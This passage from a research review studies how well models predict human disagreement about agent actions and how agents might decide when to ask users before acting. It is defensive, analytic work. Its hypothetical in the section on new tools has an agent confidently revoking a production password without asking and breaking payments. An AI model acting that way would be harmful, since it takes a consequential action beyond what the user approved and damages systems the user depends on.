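The evidence is reasonably good for new cases, mixed for new domains and new annotators, and thin for the last two rows.

### New cases and the keyword shortcut

Predictors do moderately well on new cases of a familiar kind. Zhang and Çöltekin found correlations of 0.3 to 0.45 in such a test on online comments. But a predictor can score well on these cases without having learned what makes people disagree, and it is then likely to fail when the situation changes.

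Pochampally built a deliberate example of this. After looking at the DelegationBench scenarios, he wrote a rule with three steps:

1. If the text contains one of 15 phrases that suggest a missing fact, request the fact.
2. Otherwise, if one of 14 risk words appears anywhere outside the user's instruction, ask for permission.
3. Otherwise, act.

He then compared the rule with the ten models on agreement with the annotators' majority label and on how often the answer changed between the two versions of a matched pair.

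| Method | Agreement with the majority | Matched pairs in which the answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Always act | 46.3% | 0 of 48 |
| Always ask permission | 47.7% | 0 of 48 |
| Keyword rule | 69.1% | 9 of 48 |
| Ten language models | 50.6% to 73.4% | 22 to 34 of 48 |

The rule agreed with the annotators more often than eight of the ten models did. It also came fairly close to the annotators' agreement with each other. When two of them agreed, the third gave the same answer 74% to 80% of the time. But the rule can't switch from acting to asking in any of the twelve scope pairs, because the two versions of each pair differ only in the instruction, and the rule checks for risk words everywhere except there. For example, it gives the same answer for "Move Project Sync to 3 PM" as for a request to review the calendar for conflicts.

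If scenarios with the word "permanently" usually divide annotators, a trained predictor could lower its training loss by relying on that word. Doing so would also lower the loss on test scenarios from the same source, so the usual test would not expose this reliance. The predictor would then predict disagreement about permanently deleting a temporary file, and agreement about quietly overwriting someone's thesis.

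DelegationBench has 24 scenarios that vary the wording of an action separately from its consequences. One set combines "permanently delete" or "remove" with either a disposable cache file or a file called thesis_final.docx. The ten models mostly passed this test. In the file scenarios, the consequences changed how often they acted by an average of 28 percentage points, and the wording by 2. In the code scenarios, the changes were 94 and 6 points. But these are large general models, and a small encoder trained on a few thousand votes might rely much more on the wording.

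A model passes Pochampally's matched-pair test if its answer moves in the intended direction, however far it moves. In the scope pairs, the annotators' approval share fell by 28 points, while the models' answers fell by 78 points or more. Those larger falls count as successes here, but they would be serious errors for a model meant to predict the approval share.

Good pairs are also hard to write. Pochampally's review found that 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes and reversibility changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Counting only the stakes pairs without this flaw reduced the measured effect of higher stakes from 41.7 to 12.0 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and increased it from 65 to 100 points for Claude Opus 4.8.

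### New domains

The most encouraging evidence comes from opinion polls. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 3,229 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. Given a description of a group, such as people living in the South, the models learned to predict the distribution of that group's answers to each question. The researchers then tested the models on panel surveys they had left out of the training, many on other topics, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs.

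They measured error by Wasserstein distance, as the LeWiDi organizers did for rating scales, and reported two reference points. One is the error from guessing that all answers are equally common. The other is the error from using one sample of respondents to predict another sample of the same people, which is about the lowest error any predictor could achieve.

| Predictor | Left-out panel surveys | General Social Survey |
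|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama-3-70B, prompted | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama-3-70B, fine-tuned | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Another sample of respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Prompting alone closed 27% of the gap between the guess and the limit on both tests. Fine-tuning closed 57% on the left-out surveys and 64% on the General Social Survey, so performance did not visibly drop on another institution's questions. Fine-tuning three smaller models on a random quarter of the training data gave 72% to 78% of the improvement. Putting five similar questions and their results in the prompt did not match fine-tuning, and on the left-out surveys all four models did worse with these examples than with the best prompt without examples.

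This makes it plausible that a predictor trained on a few thousand labelled actions could handle new subjects. But the surveys are more alike than calendar actions and purchases are, because they all ask American adults for their opinions, in similar language, with a short list of answers.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, covered a much wider range. They gave 45 language models questions from 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, gambles and personality tests, and compared the predicted shares of each answer with the real ones. The models received no training on the task, so this is a test of how far a general model's knowledge of people extends. The score is

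*S* = 100 × (1 − *d*(model)/*d*(equal shares)),

where *d*(model) is half the sum of the differences between the predicted and actual shares, and *d*(equal shares) is the average of the same quantity for a guess of equal shares. A perfect prediction scores 100 and the guess scores 0.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below 0. Current models would probably do better, because scores across eight of the tested models correlated strongly (0.94) with performance on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Having models reason more before answering did not help.

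For an agent, the differences between datasets matter more than the average score. The top models did best on survey questions about opinions and attitudes, and worse when they had to predict choices in gambles and moral dilemmas. On jokes, conspiracy beliefs and a test of manipulativeness, even these models often did worse than guessing that people choose every answer equally often. Someone who tested a model only on opinion surveys would have badly overestimated how well it predicts. Whether an agent may cancel a subscription is partly a matter of opinion and partly a choice about a risk, so it's unclear which of these results applies.

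Hu and colleagues also compared 13 models before and after instruction tuning. Tuning improved predictions by up to 40 points on questions where people agreed, but the benefit shrank steadily as people became more divided. It reached zero when the entropy of the answers was about 0.8 of its maximum, which is a split of about 76 to 24 on a yes-or-no question. When people were more divided than that, tuning made predictions worse. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers read probabilities from the untuned models but asked the tuned ones to state percentages. Still, tuned models seem to predict worst on the actions an agent most needs to ask about.

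DelegationBench gives a little direct evidence about agents. Across the ten models, agreement with the annotators' majority ranged from 59% to 74% on calendar scenarios and from 20% to 90% on purchases. A model's result on calendars is therefore a poor predictor of its result on purchases. All twelve scope pairs concern calendars, messages or files, so the benchmark can't show whether predictions about scope also hold for purchases, publishing or code.

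### New annotators

An agent's users will almost never be the people who labelled its training data. LeWiDi-2025 had no unseen annotators, but *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested predictions for them. The researchers gave each annotator a learned vector, much as Mokhberian and colleagues did. In one experiment, the test annotators also appeared in the training data. In the other, the researchers trained on 70% of the annotators and tested on the remaining 30%. The table shows the percentage of individual labels that a small encoder predicted correctly.

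| Dataset | Known annotators: text only | Known: with vector | New annotators: text only | New: with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 75.1 | 75.7 | 74.9 | 73.9 |
| Emotions | 63.0 | 70.0 | 62.9 | 62.0 |
| Humour | 54.3 | 58.2 | 54.3 | 53.5 |
| Inference | 40.8 | 44.2 | 40.8 | 40.3 |
| Sentiment | 47.1 | 60.2 | 43.9 | 40.8 |

The vectors helped with known annotators on every dataset but never with new ones. Adding a second vector, computed from the labels each person had given, raised accuracy on sentiment to 64.6% for known annotators and lowered it to 37.9% for new ones. This is expected, because the model has learned nothing about a new person.

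The text-only results are more reassuring because, on four of the five datasets, a model given no information about the annotators did about as well on new people as on known ones. An approval share is an average over people, so a model can predict it for new people as long as they come from a similar population.

If the population is different, the predictor needs some description of it. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) study posterior drift, which means that different people give different labels to the same text. They prove that the best classifier with descriptions has an error rate at least *γε*/2 lower than the best classifier without them. Here *γ* is the smallest gap between the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely labels, given the text and the description of the person, and *ε* is the probability that two randomly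 drawn descriptions lead to different best guesses about the same text.

Suppose half the population approves of an action with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, and the description reveals which half a person belongs to. Then *γ* is 0.8, *ε* is 0.5, and the guaranteed gain is 0.2. The actual gain is 0.4, because the error rate falls from 50% to 10%.

The approval share in this population is 0.5 with or without the descriptions, but the descriptions help predict the share when the mix of people changes. If 80% of an agent's users belong to the more permissive half, the true share is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and a predictor without their descriptions will still output 0.5.

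The gains for people outside the training data have been small. Zhu and colleagues trained a model to predict star ratings from 245,502 Amazon reviews and tested it on 1,334 new reviewers. Showing the model 20 other reviews by the same person, without their ratings, raised accuracy from 72.2% to 73.4%. The margin of error on the lower figure was 1.1 points, so this gain is uncertain.

The same paper reports a far larger gain on the sentiment data, from 49.1% to 90.5%, after the researchers added each annotator's demographic profile to the prompt. This gain probably doesn't show how well the method works for new people, because the test annotators appear to be among those in training. The training set has 1,481 annotators and the test set 878, and Deng and colleagues count 1,481 in the whole dataset. The profiles list twelve attributes, including age, income, region and politics, which is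 enough detail to single out many individuals, so the model may simply have matched them to annotators in the training set.

Descriptions of groups generalize better than knowledge of individuals. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned one of their models on 22 groups, which removed 47% of the avoidable error for those groups and 45% for age groups that were not in the training data. A developer who knows roughly who will use an agent could therefore train it with group descriptions, provided that the training votes come with similar descriptions of the annotators. Naming a group in the prompt is less reliable. On questions that divide groups, the best models in Hu and colleagues' study scored lower when asked about a specific group than about the general population, by 1 point for groups defined by gender and 10 for groups defined by religious practice.

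### A new meaning of the label

Construct shift may weaken the predictions more than any of these changes. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) found that a model's signal for detecting disagreement about toxic comments fell almost to chance on hate speech from another platform, although the model still classified the comments well.

Training on one kind of human response transfers to others to some extent. Hu and colleagues tested Centaur, a version of Llama fine-tuned on a large collection of psychology experiments. It scored 8.5, better than the original Llama model, but an ordinary instruction-tuned version scored 16.6.

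The correct label for an agent's action can change even when the action stays the same. Suppose annotators split evenly over whether an agent may decline meetings on a user's behalf, and the user's company then writes a policy that allows it. A predictor trained on the old votes will still predict an even split, so the agent will keep asking even though the policy allows it to act. A language model that reads the policy can do much better. When Pochampally gave three models explicit written rules, they chose correctly between acting and asking at least 97% of the time. It therefore makes sense for an agent to check for an applicable rule first and use predicted disagreement only where no rule applies.

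### New tools and false agreement

None of these studies tests a trained predictor on a kind of tool that was missing from its training data. The survey and text datasets contain no tools, and Pochampally tested general models rather than training a predictor on some tools and testing it on others. Yet agents often gain new tools, and a wrong prediction could be most harmful when an agent uses one of them.

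Suppose an agent uses the predictor trained on files and calendars, and a user tells it, "The nightly report can't log in to the database. Please fix it." The agent finds that the password has expired and proposes to create a new one and cancel the old one. This password is a production credential, which live systems use to connect to one another. If the payment service still uses the old password, cancelling it will stop payments.

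Suppose an agent is considering whether to replace a password, and the predictor's training data contains no actions involving credentials. The data does contain many requests to fix something by replacing an old value with a new one, such as a corrected meeting time or an updated file, and nearly all annotators approved of them. The predictor outputs an approval share of 0.96, which the agent treats as near-consensus, so it goes ahead without asking. Engineers who know what else might depend on the password could be evenly divided or mostly opposed.

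Ordinary training does not prevent this. The loss penalizes wrong outputs only on the training actions, and the network's outputs for other actions depend on how it fitted those. Confidence can even grow with distance from the training data. In a simple predictor, the last layer computes a weighted sum *z* of the numbers that represent the action and outputs *q* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). A familiar action with *z* = 2.2 gets a predicted approval share of 0.90. An unfamiliar action twice as far out in the same direction has *z* = 4.4 and gets 0.99.

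Wrongly predicting that annotators would agree does much more harm than wrongly predicting that they would disagree. If the predictor falls back on 0.5 for unfamiliar actions, the agent may ask an unnecessary question, but a false prediction of agreement lets it act without asking, and the user finds out only afterwards.

### Why the agent needs a measure of unfamiliarity

An agent can't tell from the number 0.96 whether it reflects hundreds of votes on similar actions or a guess about something new, so it also needs a measure of how far the action is from the training data. One option is to measure the distance between the encoder's representation of the new action and those of the nearest training actions. Another is to train several predictors and check whether their outputs diverge, although the error estimates from Johnson and colleagues' ensemble of eight networks were far too low.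 The simplest option is to check the action against a list of the tools that appear in the training data, which would catch the credential example.

When the measure is high, the agent should not rely on the predicted share, even if the prediction looks confident. It could instead read the tool's documentation, check what depends on the password, or ask the user.

An action's unfamiliarity to the predictor doesn't indicate what people think of it. A tool that compresses old log files may be new to the predictor and acceptable to everyone. An agent that asked about every unfamiliar action would ask too often each time it gained a tool, until someone collected votes on how people want the agent to use that tool.

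A low value also doesn't guarantee that the prediction is right. An encoder may place the two versions of a scope pair close together even though people judge them differently, because changing "staging" to "production" alters only one word in a long description. And if the annotators or the meaning of the label change while the actions stay the same, a measure based only on the actions can't detect the change. A developer would have to collect some new votes and compare them with the predictions.

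### A fair test

A convincing test would need test actions that aren't close variants of the training actions. A random split doesn't ensure this when scenarios come in pairs. If a researcher randomly puts 80% of the DelegationBench scenarios in the training set, each paired scenario in the test set has about an 80% chance of having its near-twin in the training set. All scenarios in a family, including any paraphrases, should go in the same set.

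The researcher should also hold out whole tools. With 40 tools and 25 actions for each, one could train on 32 tools and test on the other eight, repeating this five times so that each tool is tested once. Some scenario families span several tools, such as cleaning up old items in a folder and in an inbox. If any scenario from a family is in the test set, the whole family should be excluded from the training set. Comparing the results with a second test, on new actions with familiar tools, would show how much accuracy drops when the tool is also new.

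Ten votes on each of these 1,000 actions would take 10,000 judgments. The test annotators should come from the same population as the training annotators, but should not have labelled any of the training actions. If students judge the calendar actions and engineers judge the credential actions, a drop in accuracy could come from the new tool or from the new annotators. The annotators also need to understand the tools. People who don't know what cancelling a password can break may all approve of it, and the predictor would then score well for predicting their mistaken approval.

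The score should account for noise in the votes. If *k* of *n* annotators approve an action with true approval share *p*, the expected squared error of a prediction *q* is

E[(*q* − *k*/*n*)²] = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*.

The last term remains even if the prediction is perfect. Its size can be estimated from the votes, as the average of *k*(*n* − *k*)/(*n*²(*n* − 1)). Call this average *N*. A constant guess, equal to the average approval share in the training data, gives the other reference point. The score is then

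1 − (model's error − *N*)/(constant guess's error − *N*),

which is 0 for the constant guess and 1 for a perfect predictor. If the approval shares vary as much as they seem to in DelegationBench, the two reference points would be roughly as follows:

| Votes per action | Error of a constant guess | Error of a perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.173 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.146 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.001 |

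A model with an error of 0.080 on ten votes per action would score about 0.49. It should also beat a keyword rule and a current language model's direct estimate of the proportion of people who would approve. If it doesn't beat the language model on new tools, it has learned nothing from the training votes that carries over. Comparing the predicted and observed changes in approval between matched pairs would also check for shortcuts. With ten votes on each version, the observed change in a single pair could easily be off by 20 points, but the average over 48 pairs would be accurate to about 3 points.

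An average score can still hide the credential problem, so the researcher should separately check the actions for which the model predicts at least 95% approval. Any of these actions that gets seven or fewer approvals out of ten would count as a false agreement. An action with a true approval share of 0.5 would be counted this way 95% of the time, compared with about 1% of the time for an action with a true share of 0.95.

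The number of tools limits what such a test can show. If the 40 tools are a random sample of those agents will encounter, and the model produces no serious false agreement on any of them, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails on fewer than about 7% of tools. Labelling more actions for the same 40 tools would not lower that figure.

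## Predicting the answer of one particular user

An agent can know what share of people would approve an action and still misjudge whether its own user would. If 60% would approve, an agent that assumes approval goes against the wishes of the other 40%. The scope of a request also depends on what the user takes for granted. One could therefore object that the split among annotators is irrelevant, and that the agent should learn about its own user instead.

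An agent often knows almost nothing about its user. For a user drawn at random from the population, *p* is the probability of approval, so it is the best available guess until the user has answered some questions. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) describes the usual way to build on such a guess, which is to form a prior (a starting estimate) from other people's choices and update it with the user's own choices using Bayes' rule. This works if the other people come from the same population as the user and faced a comparable task.

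A developer without such data can ask a language model for the prior. On seven datasets of choices about travel, cars, beer and credit cards, Arcanjo and colleagues found that a model's prior was as useful as a survey of roughly 6 to 40 people. It might be less useful for agents, since *PrivacySIM* (2026) notes that people's privacy norms around AI are still emerging and that language models are unlikely to know them.

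### Predicting data-sharing permissions

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of predicting one user's permissions. They recruited 205 people in the US, removed two for invalid responses, and asked the rest to train an imaginary personal assistant by answering 20 permission questions each. For example, a user might ask for last year's tax filing, and the tax tool might request the user's social security number. Participants could choose "always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never share". The study covers only data sharing, so its results may not apply to actions such as deleting files.

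Participants disagreed sharply about some types of data. The standard deviation of their answers was 0.498 for account credentials and 0.485 for passport documents, compared with 0.125 for music listening history. On a yes-or-no question, these figures correspond to splits of about 54–46, 62–38 and 98–2.

The researchers' predictor has two parts. The first is a language model, o3-mini, whose prompt contains the user's past decisions, demographic details and attitudes to privacy and AI. The second is collaborative filtering, the method behind many shopping recommendations. It uses everyone's recorded decisions to learn one vector for each user and one for each request, and predicts approval when the two vectors match well. The combined system adds the most confident predictions from collaborative filtering to the language model's prompt. Adding all of them made the results worse.

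The table shows accuracy when each method had to decide every request, and when it decided only those on which it was most confident.

| Method | Accuracy, all requests | Accuracy, confident requests | Coverage, confident requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's own history | 84.4% | 89.9% | 18.8% |
| Similar users | 83.3% | 95.8% | 27.3% |
| Both | 85.1% | 94.4% | 25.9% |

Always predicting "share" would be right 69.3% of the time, because 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions were approvals. Combining the user's own history with data from similar users improved accuracy by only 0.7 points over the user's history alone, but reduced the proportion of refusals that the system wrongly treated as approvals from 17.9% to 15.2%. Data from similar users helped more with the confident predictions, but at 94.4% accuracy the combined system would leave about three quarters of the requests to the user.

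Accuracy rose by 10.8 points, from 66.9% with no past decisions, when the model had the user's decisions from only one to four queries. A query can involve several types of data, so this history may include about eight separate answers. Always predicting "share" would score higher than 66.9%, but it would override every refusal, while the model overrode 30.6% of them.

This doesn't show that other people's answers are a poor starting point for predicting a new user's, because without history the model relied on the user's demographics and attitudes, not on how others had answered the same request. A fairer test would predict that every new user will give the majority answer to each request, but Wu and colleagues do not report one.

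### The missing "ask me next time" answers

The researchers trained and tested the predictor only on "always share" and "never share" answers. On average, participants chose "always" for 33.8% of the data that a task needed and "never" for 10.7%. They wanted the assistant to ask again about the remaining 55.5%, and for work files in a cloud drive that share was 71.8%. The researchers also excluded people who gave "always" or "never" answers on fewer than five queries, which left 181 participants and probably removed some of those who most wanted to be asked.

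The 85.1% therefore measures how well the system predicts decisions that people were willing to make once and for all. It excludes the answers that an agent most needs for deciding when to ask.

For every tool in the study, most of the removed answers were "yes, but ask me next time". An agent could confidently and correctly predict that these participants would approve of the sharing, and still be wrong to share without asking. Researchers building a dataset about scope should therefore ask people separately whether an action is acceptable and whether they would want the agent to check first.

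The predictor's confidence may be a poor substitute for the second answer. Low confidence means the model cannot reliably predict whether this user would always share or never share, which is different from predicting that the user wants to be asked. The researchers published their data, so someone could check whether confidence is lower on the answers they removed.

### Users and data that are hard to predict

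Accuracy also varied widely between users. It averaged 97.6% for the fifth of users whom the system predicted best and 69.7% for the fifth it predicted worst. For one user it was 49.0%. This person usually shared data about travel, health and the smart home, but refused to share data about finance, shopping and social media. A model given mostly answers from one group of topics wrongly predicted the same response for the other.

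Variation between domains explains only part of the gap. Among the worst-predicted users, 22.2% varied strongly between domains, compared with 13.9% of the best-predicted. The worst-predicted users had also answered fewer queries, and recommendations from similar users were correct less often for them (89.5%, against 99.5%). When those recommendations were wrong, the language model usually followed them. Recommendations from similar users can therefore mislead an agent about an unusual user even when the agent has some of that user's own answers.

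The system also did worst on the types of data that divided people most:

| Type of data | Approximate split among participants | Accuracy of the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Employment details | 54–46 | 63.6% |
| Driver's licence number | 60–40 | 71.4% |
| Payment method details | 63–37 | 59.1% |
| Travel destination | 93–7 | 95.5% |
| Hobbies and interests | 97–3 | 100% |

Some of this pattern is inevitable, since guessing the majority answer works well when nearly everyone agrees. But even a personalized system can use a split in the crowd as a warning that its prediction about an individual is likely to be wrong. Wu and colleagues suggest leaving such data out of automatic decisions.

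### The user's own answers against the crowd's

Two other studies compare personal history with general opinion more directly. *CIDER* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked 169 people about situations where someone shares private information, such as a coach telling a close friend about an athlete's medical problem. For each situation, participants accepted or rejected nine messages that varied in how detailed they were and how easily they identified the person they were about.

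Two people judging the same situation agreed on 59% of the messages on average, while one person's answers matched across two different situations 64% of the time. A person's answers in other situations were therefore slightly more useful for predicting their answer than a stranger's answers to the same question. GPT-5.4 predicted 61.87% of individual answers correctly with no history and 72.45% after seeing the same person's answers in six other situations. As in the permission study, it was less accurate where people disagreed more, falling from 75.94% in the third of situations with the most agreement to 69.12% in the third with the least.

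The researchers also compared GPT-5.4's personal predictions with the average answer of the other participants. The personal prediction was closer to the participant's actual answer in 67.92% of 636 cases and further away in 28.30%. This comparison somewhat favors the personal predictions, because each average came from only about four other people and the error measure penalizes averages. If 60% of people accept a message, predicting 0.6 misses a random person's answer by 0.48 on average, while predicting "yes" (1) misses by 0.40.

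*Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) used 500 people's judgments about data held by smart-home assistants. GPT-5's F1 score for identifying requests the user would approve was 58.4% when it received general norms, such as that sharing with neighbours is inappropriate. The score rose to 79.0% when it instead received 60 of the user's own past judgments. But a short list of norms summarizes the crowd's judgments much more crudely than the share of people who approve each request.

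Their own system decides a request only if an earlier judgment logically settles it. For example, a user who let the agent give a bank a full social security number to open an account would presumably allow a partial number for the same purpose. If no earlier judgment applies, or the ones that apply are tied, the system asks the user. With GPT-5, it decided 76% of the requests, and its F1 score for approvals rose to 87.4%. The requests it passed to the user were harder. When GPT-5 had to judge them from the user's history, it scored only 60.4%.

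This method has the agent ask when the user's past decisions don't cover the case, rather than when annotators disagree. It needs a long history of those decisions, and Flemings and colleagues did not test it on new users, for whom annotator disagreement is most useful.

### Updating the crowd's estimate

An agent can start from the crowd and move towards its user as answers arrive. One simple method treats the crowd's estimate as if it were *w* earlier answers from the user, a share *p* of them approvals. If the user then approves *k* of *n* similar actions, the new estimate is

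(*wp* + *k*)/(*w* + *n*).

This is Bayes' rule, assuming that people's individual probabilities of approving follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1.

Suppose *p* is 0.6 and the assumed weight *w* is 5, so the crowd counts as three approvals and two refusals. The estimate rises to 6/8 = 0.75 if the user approves three similar actions, and falls to 3/8 = 0.375 if the user refuses all three.

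The weight should reflect how much people differ from one another, and adding more annotators does not increase it. With *q* as one person's probability of approving, a beta distribution gives

*w* = *p*(1 − *p*)/Var(*q*) − 1.

The weight *w* is infinite if everyone is equally undecided, and close to zero if people hold firm and opposing views. In the DelegationBench figures, about half of the disagreement seemed to come from lasting differences between people, which would make *w* equal to 1. But those figures came from rewordings of the same scenario. Answers about merely similar actions are weaker evidence, so *w* should be higher when predicting from them.

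| Weight of the crowd | Estimate after three approvals | Estimate after three refusals | Approvals in a row needed to reach 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 5 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 20 |

The calculation also depends on which actions count as similar. Flemings and colleagues examined 20 wrong answers from a model that reasoned freely over past judgments, and found that 14 came from false equivalences, such as assuming that a user who shares contacts with close friends would share them with housemates. Population data can help. The system in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it to learn which preferences tend to go together, so one answer can change its estimates for questions it never asked. It matched simulated users' preferences about answer style better than reinforcement learning did (80.8%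 against 68.5%), but nobody appears to have tried it on permissions.

Approvals may also deserve less weight than refusals. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of the practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they had become less careful with requests over time, and 20.6% approved by default. The researchers warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If each approval counts as half an answer, three of them raise the estimate in the example from 0.6 to only 0.69. Refusals are also ambiguous, because the user may be rejecting one command or the whole approach.

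*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a coding agent that learns from one developer in a similar way. A small classifier starts from general engineering assumptions and adjusts after each approval or denial. In a test with 11 file changes and invented developers, the agent checked in with a cautious developer six times, including all four times a judge model considered necessary. It checked in with a permissive developer four times, none of which the judge considered necessary. Some of these checks were deliberate, because the agent always checks in about certain changes, however much the developer trusts it.

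An agent that stops asking no longer receives answers, so it may not notice when the user's preferences change. Flemings and colleagues suggest occasionally asking the user to confirm a decision the agent could have made alone.

### When the crowd's view should still count

Even a long history of a user's decisions can contain mistakes. When participants in the permission study wrongly believed that a task needed certain data, they agreed to share it 78% of the time. If a user routinely approves something that most people would refuse, the agent has a reason to check that the user understands the request before treating the approvals as a standing preference.

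The crowd's judgment also matters when an action affects other people. A user may always have let the agent pass on friends' news, but the friends may feel differently about it. Guo and colleagues chose situations in which sharing violates privacy norms, yet participants accepted almost exactly half of the messages. An agent that learned only from a permissive user could reveal a lot about people who never agreed to it.

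One study assigned participants to judge from the perspective of the sender, the recipient or the person whose information was at stake. A developer could collect votes about scope in the same way and separately track the share of approvals from participants judging as the people an action affects. The agent would then ask the user before acting when either that share or its estimate of the user's own approval was low. The user can't consent on a friend's behalf, but the question gives the user a chance to check with the friend first.

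## Turning a predicted split into a decision to ask

Whether an agent should ask before acting depends on how likely its user is to approve the action, how much harm a mistake would do, how much the user would lose if the agent did nothing, and how much of a nuisance the question would be. An approval probability of 0.9 may be high enough to tidy a folder without asking but too low to delete a database.

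### Deriving the rule

Let *p* be the probability that the user would approve the action. The agent uses the approval share for *p* unless it has an updated estimate for its own user. Let *H* be the harm if the agent takes an action the user would have objected to, *B* the benefit the user loses if the agent skips an action they would have approved, and *c* the burden of asking a question.

| Option | Cost if the user would approve | Cost if the user would object | Expected cost |
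|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | *H* | (1 − *p*)*H* |
| Leave undone | *B* | 0 | *pB* |
| Ask | *c* | *c* | *c* |

Asking costs less than acting when *c* < (1 − *p*)*H*, which rearranges to *p* < 1 − *c*/*H*. It costs less than leaving the action undone when *c* < *pB*, or *p* > *c*/*B*. The agent should therefore ask when

*c*/*B* < *p* < 1 − *c*/*H*.

The agent should act if *p* is above this range and not act if *p* is below it. If *c*/*B* + *c*/*H* is 1 or more, as when *B* and *H* are both 2*c*, the range is empty and the agent should not ask. It should then act if *p* is above *H*/(*B* + *H*).

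*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) derived two thresholds of this kind for LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft Outlook. LookOut used the text of an email to estimate how likely the user was to want to schedule a meeting. It opened the calendar and drafted an appointment if this probability was above the higher threshold, asked if it was between the two, and did nothing if it was below the lower one. The thresholds could vary with the situation. For instance, an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold for acting is higher then. *CATWAY* (2026) applies the same comparison to a robot that can execute a command, ask about it or refuse it, and settles ties in favour of asking.

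Only the ratios *c*/*B* and *c*/*H* matter, so a developer can set *c* to 1 and express *B* and *H* as numbers of questions. To estimate *H*, the developer could ask users how many needless questions they would put up with to avoid one such mistake.

The derivation assumes that the user's answer is correct. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) considers an agent whose helper is right with probability *r*. In the simplest case, this lowers the threshold for acting from 1 − *c*/*H* to *r* − *c*/*H*.

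It also assumes that users don't mind an agent acting without asking if they approve of the action. Participants in the permission study by Wu and colleagues often did mind, since "yes, but ask me next time" was a common answer. A developer could add a penalty *s* for acting without asking, which raises the upper threshold to 1 − (*c* − *s*)/*H*. If *s* is as large as *c*, the agent should never act without asking, however high *p* is.

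### The same split, different decisions

In the Downloads example, suppose a question costs 1 and the user loses 4 if the agent fails to remove a file they wanted gone. Wrongly moving a file to the trash does harm of 5, because the user can restore it. Wrongly deleting it permanently does harm of 100. The table also includes a holiday photo that the agent is considering moving to the trash. (All the figures are invented.)

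| Proposed action | *p* | *p*(1 − *p*) | Cost of acting | Cost of leaving undone | Cost of asking | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a thumbnail to the trash | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 1 | Act |
| Delete a thumbnail permanently | 0.9 | 0.09 | 10 | 3.6 | 1 | Ask |
| Move a holiday photo to the trash | 0.1 | 0.09 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 1 | Leave undone |

Disagreement is identical in all three rows, but the best option is different each time. The first two rows differ only in the stakes, and the first and third differ only in which side the majority is on.

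A rule that asks whenever *p*(1 − *p*) exceeds a fixed level asks over a range of *p* that is symmetric around 0.5. The cost rule's range is symmetric only if *B* equals *H*. For moving something to the trash, the agent should ask when *p* is between 0.25 and 0.8, which is nearly symmetric, so a disagreement threshold would work nearly as well. For permanent deletion, it should ask when *p* is between 0.25 and 0.99. A disagreement rule that asks about a permanent deletion that 98% of people approve would also ask about one that 98% reject. If it used the same level for every action, it would also ask unnecessarily about moving a thumbnail to the trash when 98% approve.

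### A test on content moderation

Nobody appears to have compared these two rules on agents, but Yadav ran a similar comparison for content moderation, where a system can remove a comment, leave it up or send it to a person. The comparison used 142,658 online comments, each with the share of annotators who called it toxic. Comments that divided annotators were deliberately over-represented.

The model, a cheap commercial one that returns probabilities instead of text, answered ten yes-or-no questions about each comment. The first was whether the comment was toxic, and six others were about particular kinds of toxicity, such as threats and insults. Yadav compared two cues for sending a comment to a person. One was low confidence, meaning an answer close to 50% on the first question. The other was the spread over sub-questions, meaning the average entropy of the six answers about kinds of toxicity.

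The table shows how well each cue detected the quarter of comments with the most disagreement, measured by AUC, and how much loss the resulting decisions incurred over all levels of coverage.

| Cue | Detecting disagreement (AUC, higher is better) | Cost (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.46 | 0.504 |
| Spread over sub-questions | 0.75 | 0.542 |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 0.546 |

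The model's confidence didn't help find comments that people disagreed about. For example, the model gave a 96% probability of being toxic to a sarcastic comment that thanked somebody for demonstrating their "lack of a functioning brain", but only 59% of annotators agreed. Confidence was better for reducing cost than the cue that detected disagreement, which was barely better than chance. Even so, confidence scored well below the best possible 0.417.

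The cost rule explains why. Leaving up a toxic comment cost 5, removing a harmless one cost 1, and human review cost 0.5. If removal is the action, then *B* = 5, *H* = 1 and *c* = 0.5, so review is worthwhile when between 10% and 50% of annotators call the comment toxic. At an even split, removing the comment has an expected cost of 0.5, the same as review, so review saves nothing. Review saves most when about one annotator in six calls the comment toxic. Even a perfect predictor of disagreement would therefore have sent the wrong comments to review first, because disagreement is highest at an even split.

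Confidence did well partly by luck. The model exaggerated toxicity so much that when it answered 50%, only about 24% of annotators had called the comment toxic, which happens to be close to the one-in-six point. After Yadav recalibrated the probabilities to match the annotators' votes, sending the comments closest to 50% gave a cost of 0.554, slightly worse than choosing at random. Sending those with the highest expected cost of an automatic decision gave 0.505, about the same as the original confidence cue. A developer with calibrated probabilities can therefore calculate the expected cost directly instead of relying on this coincidence.

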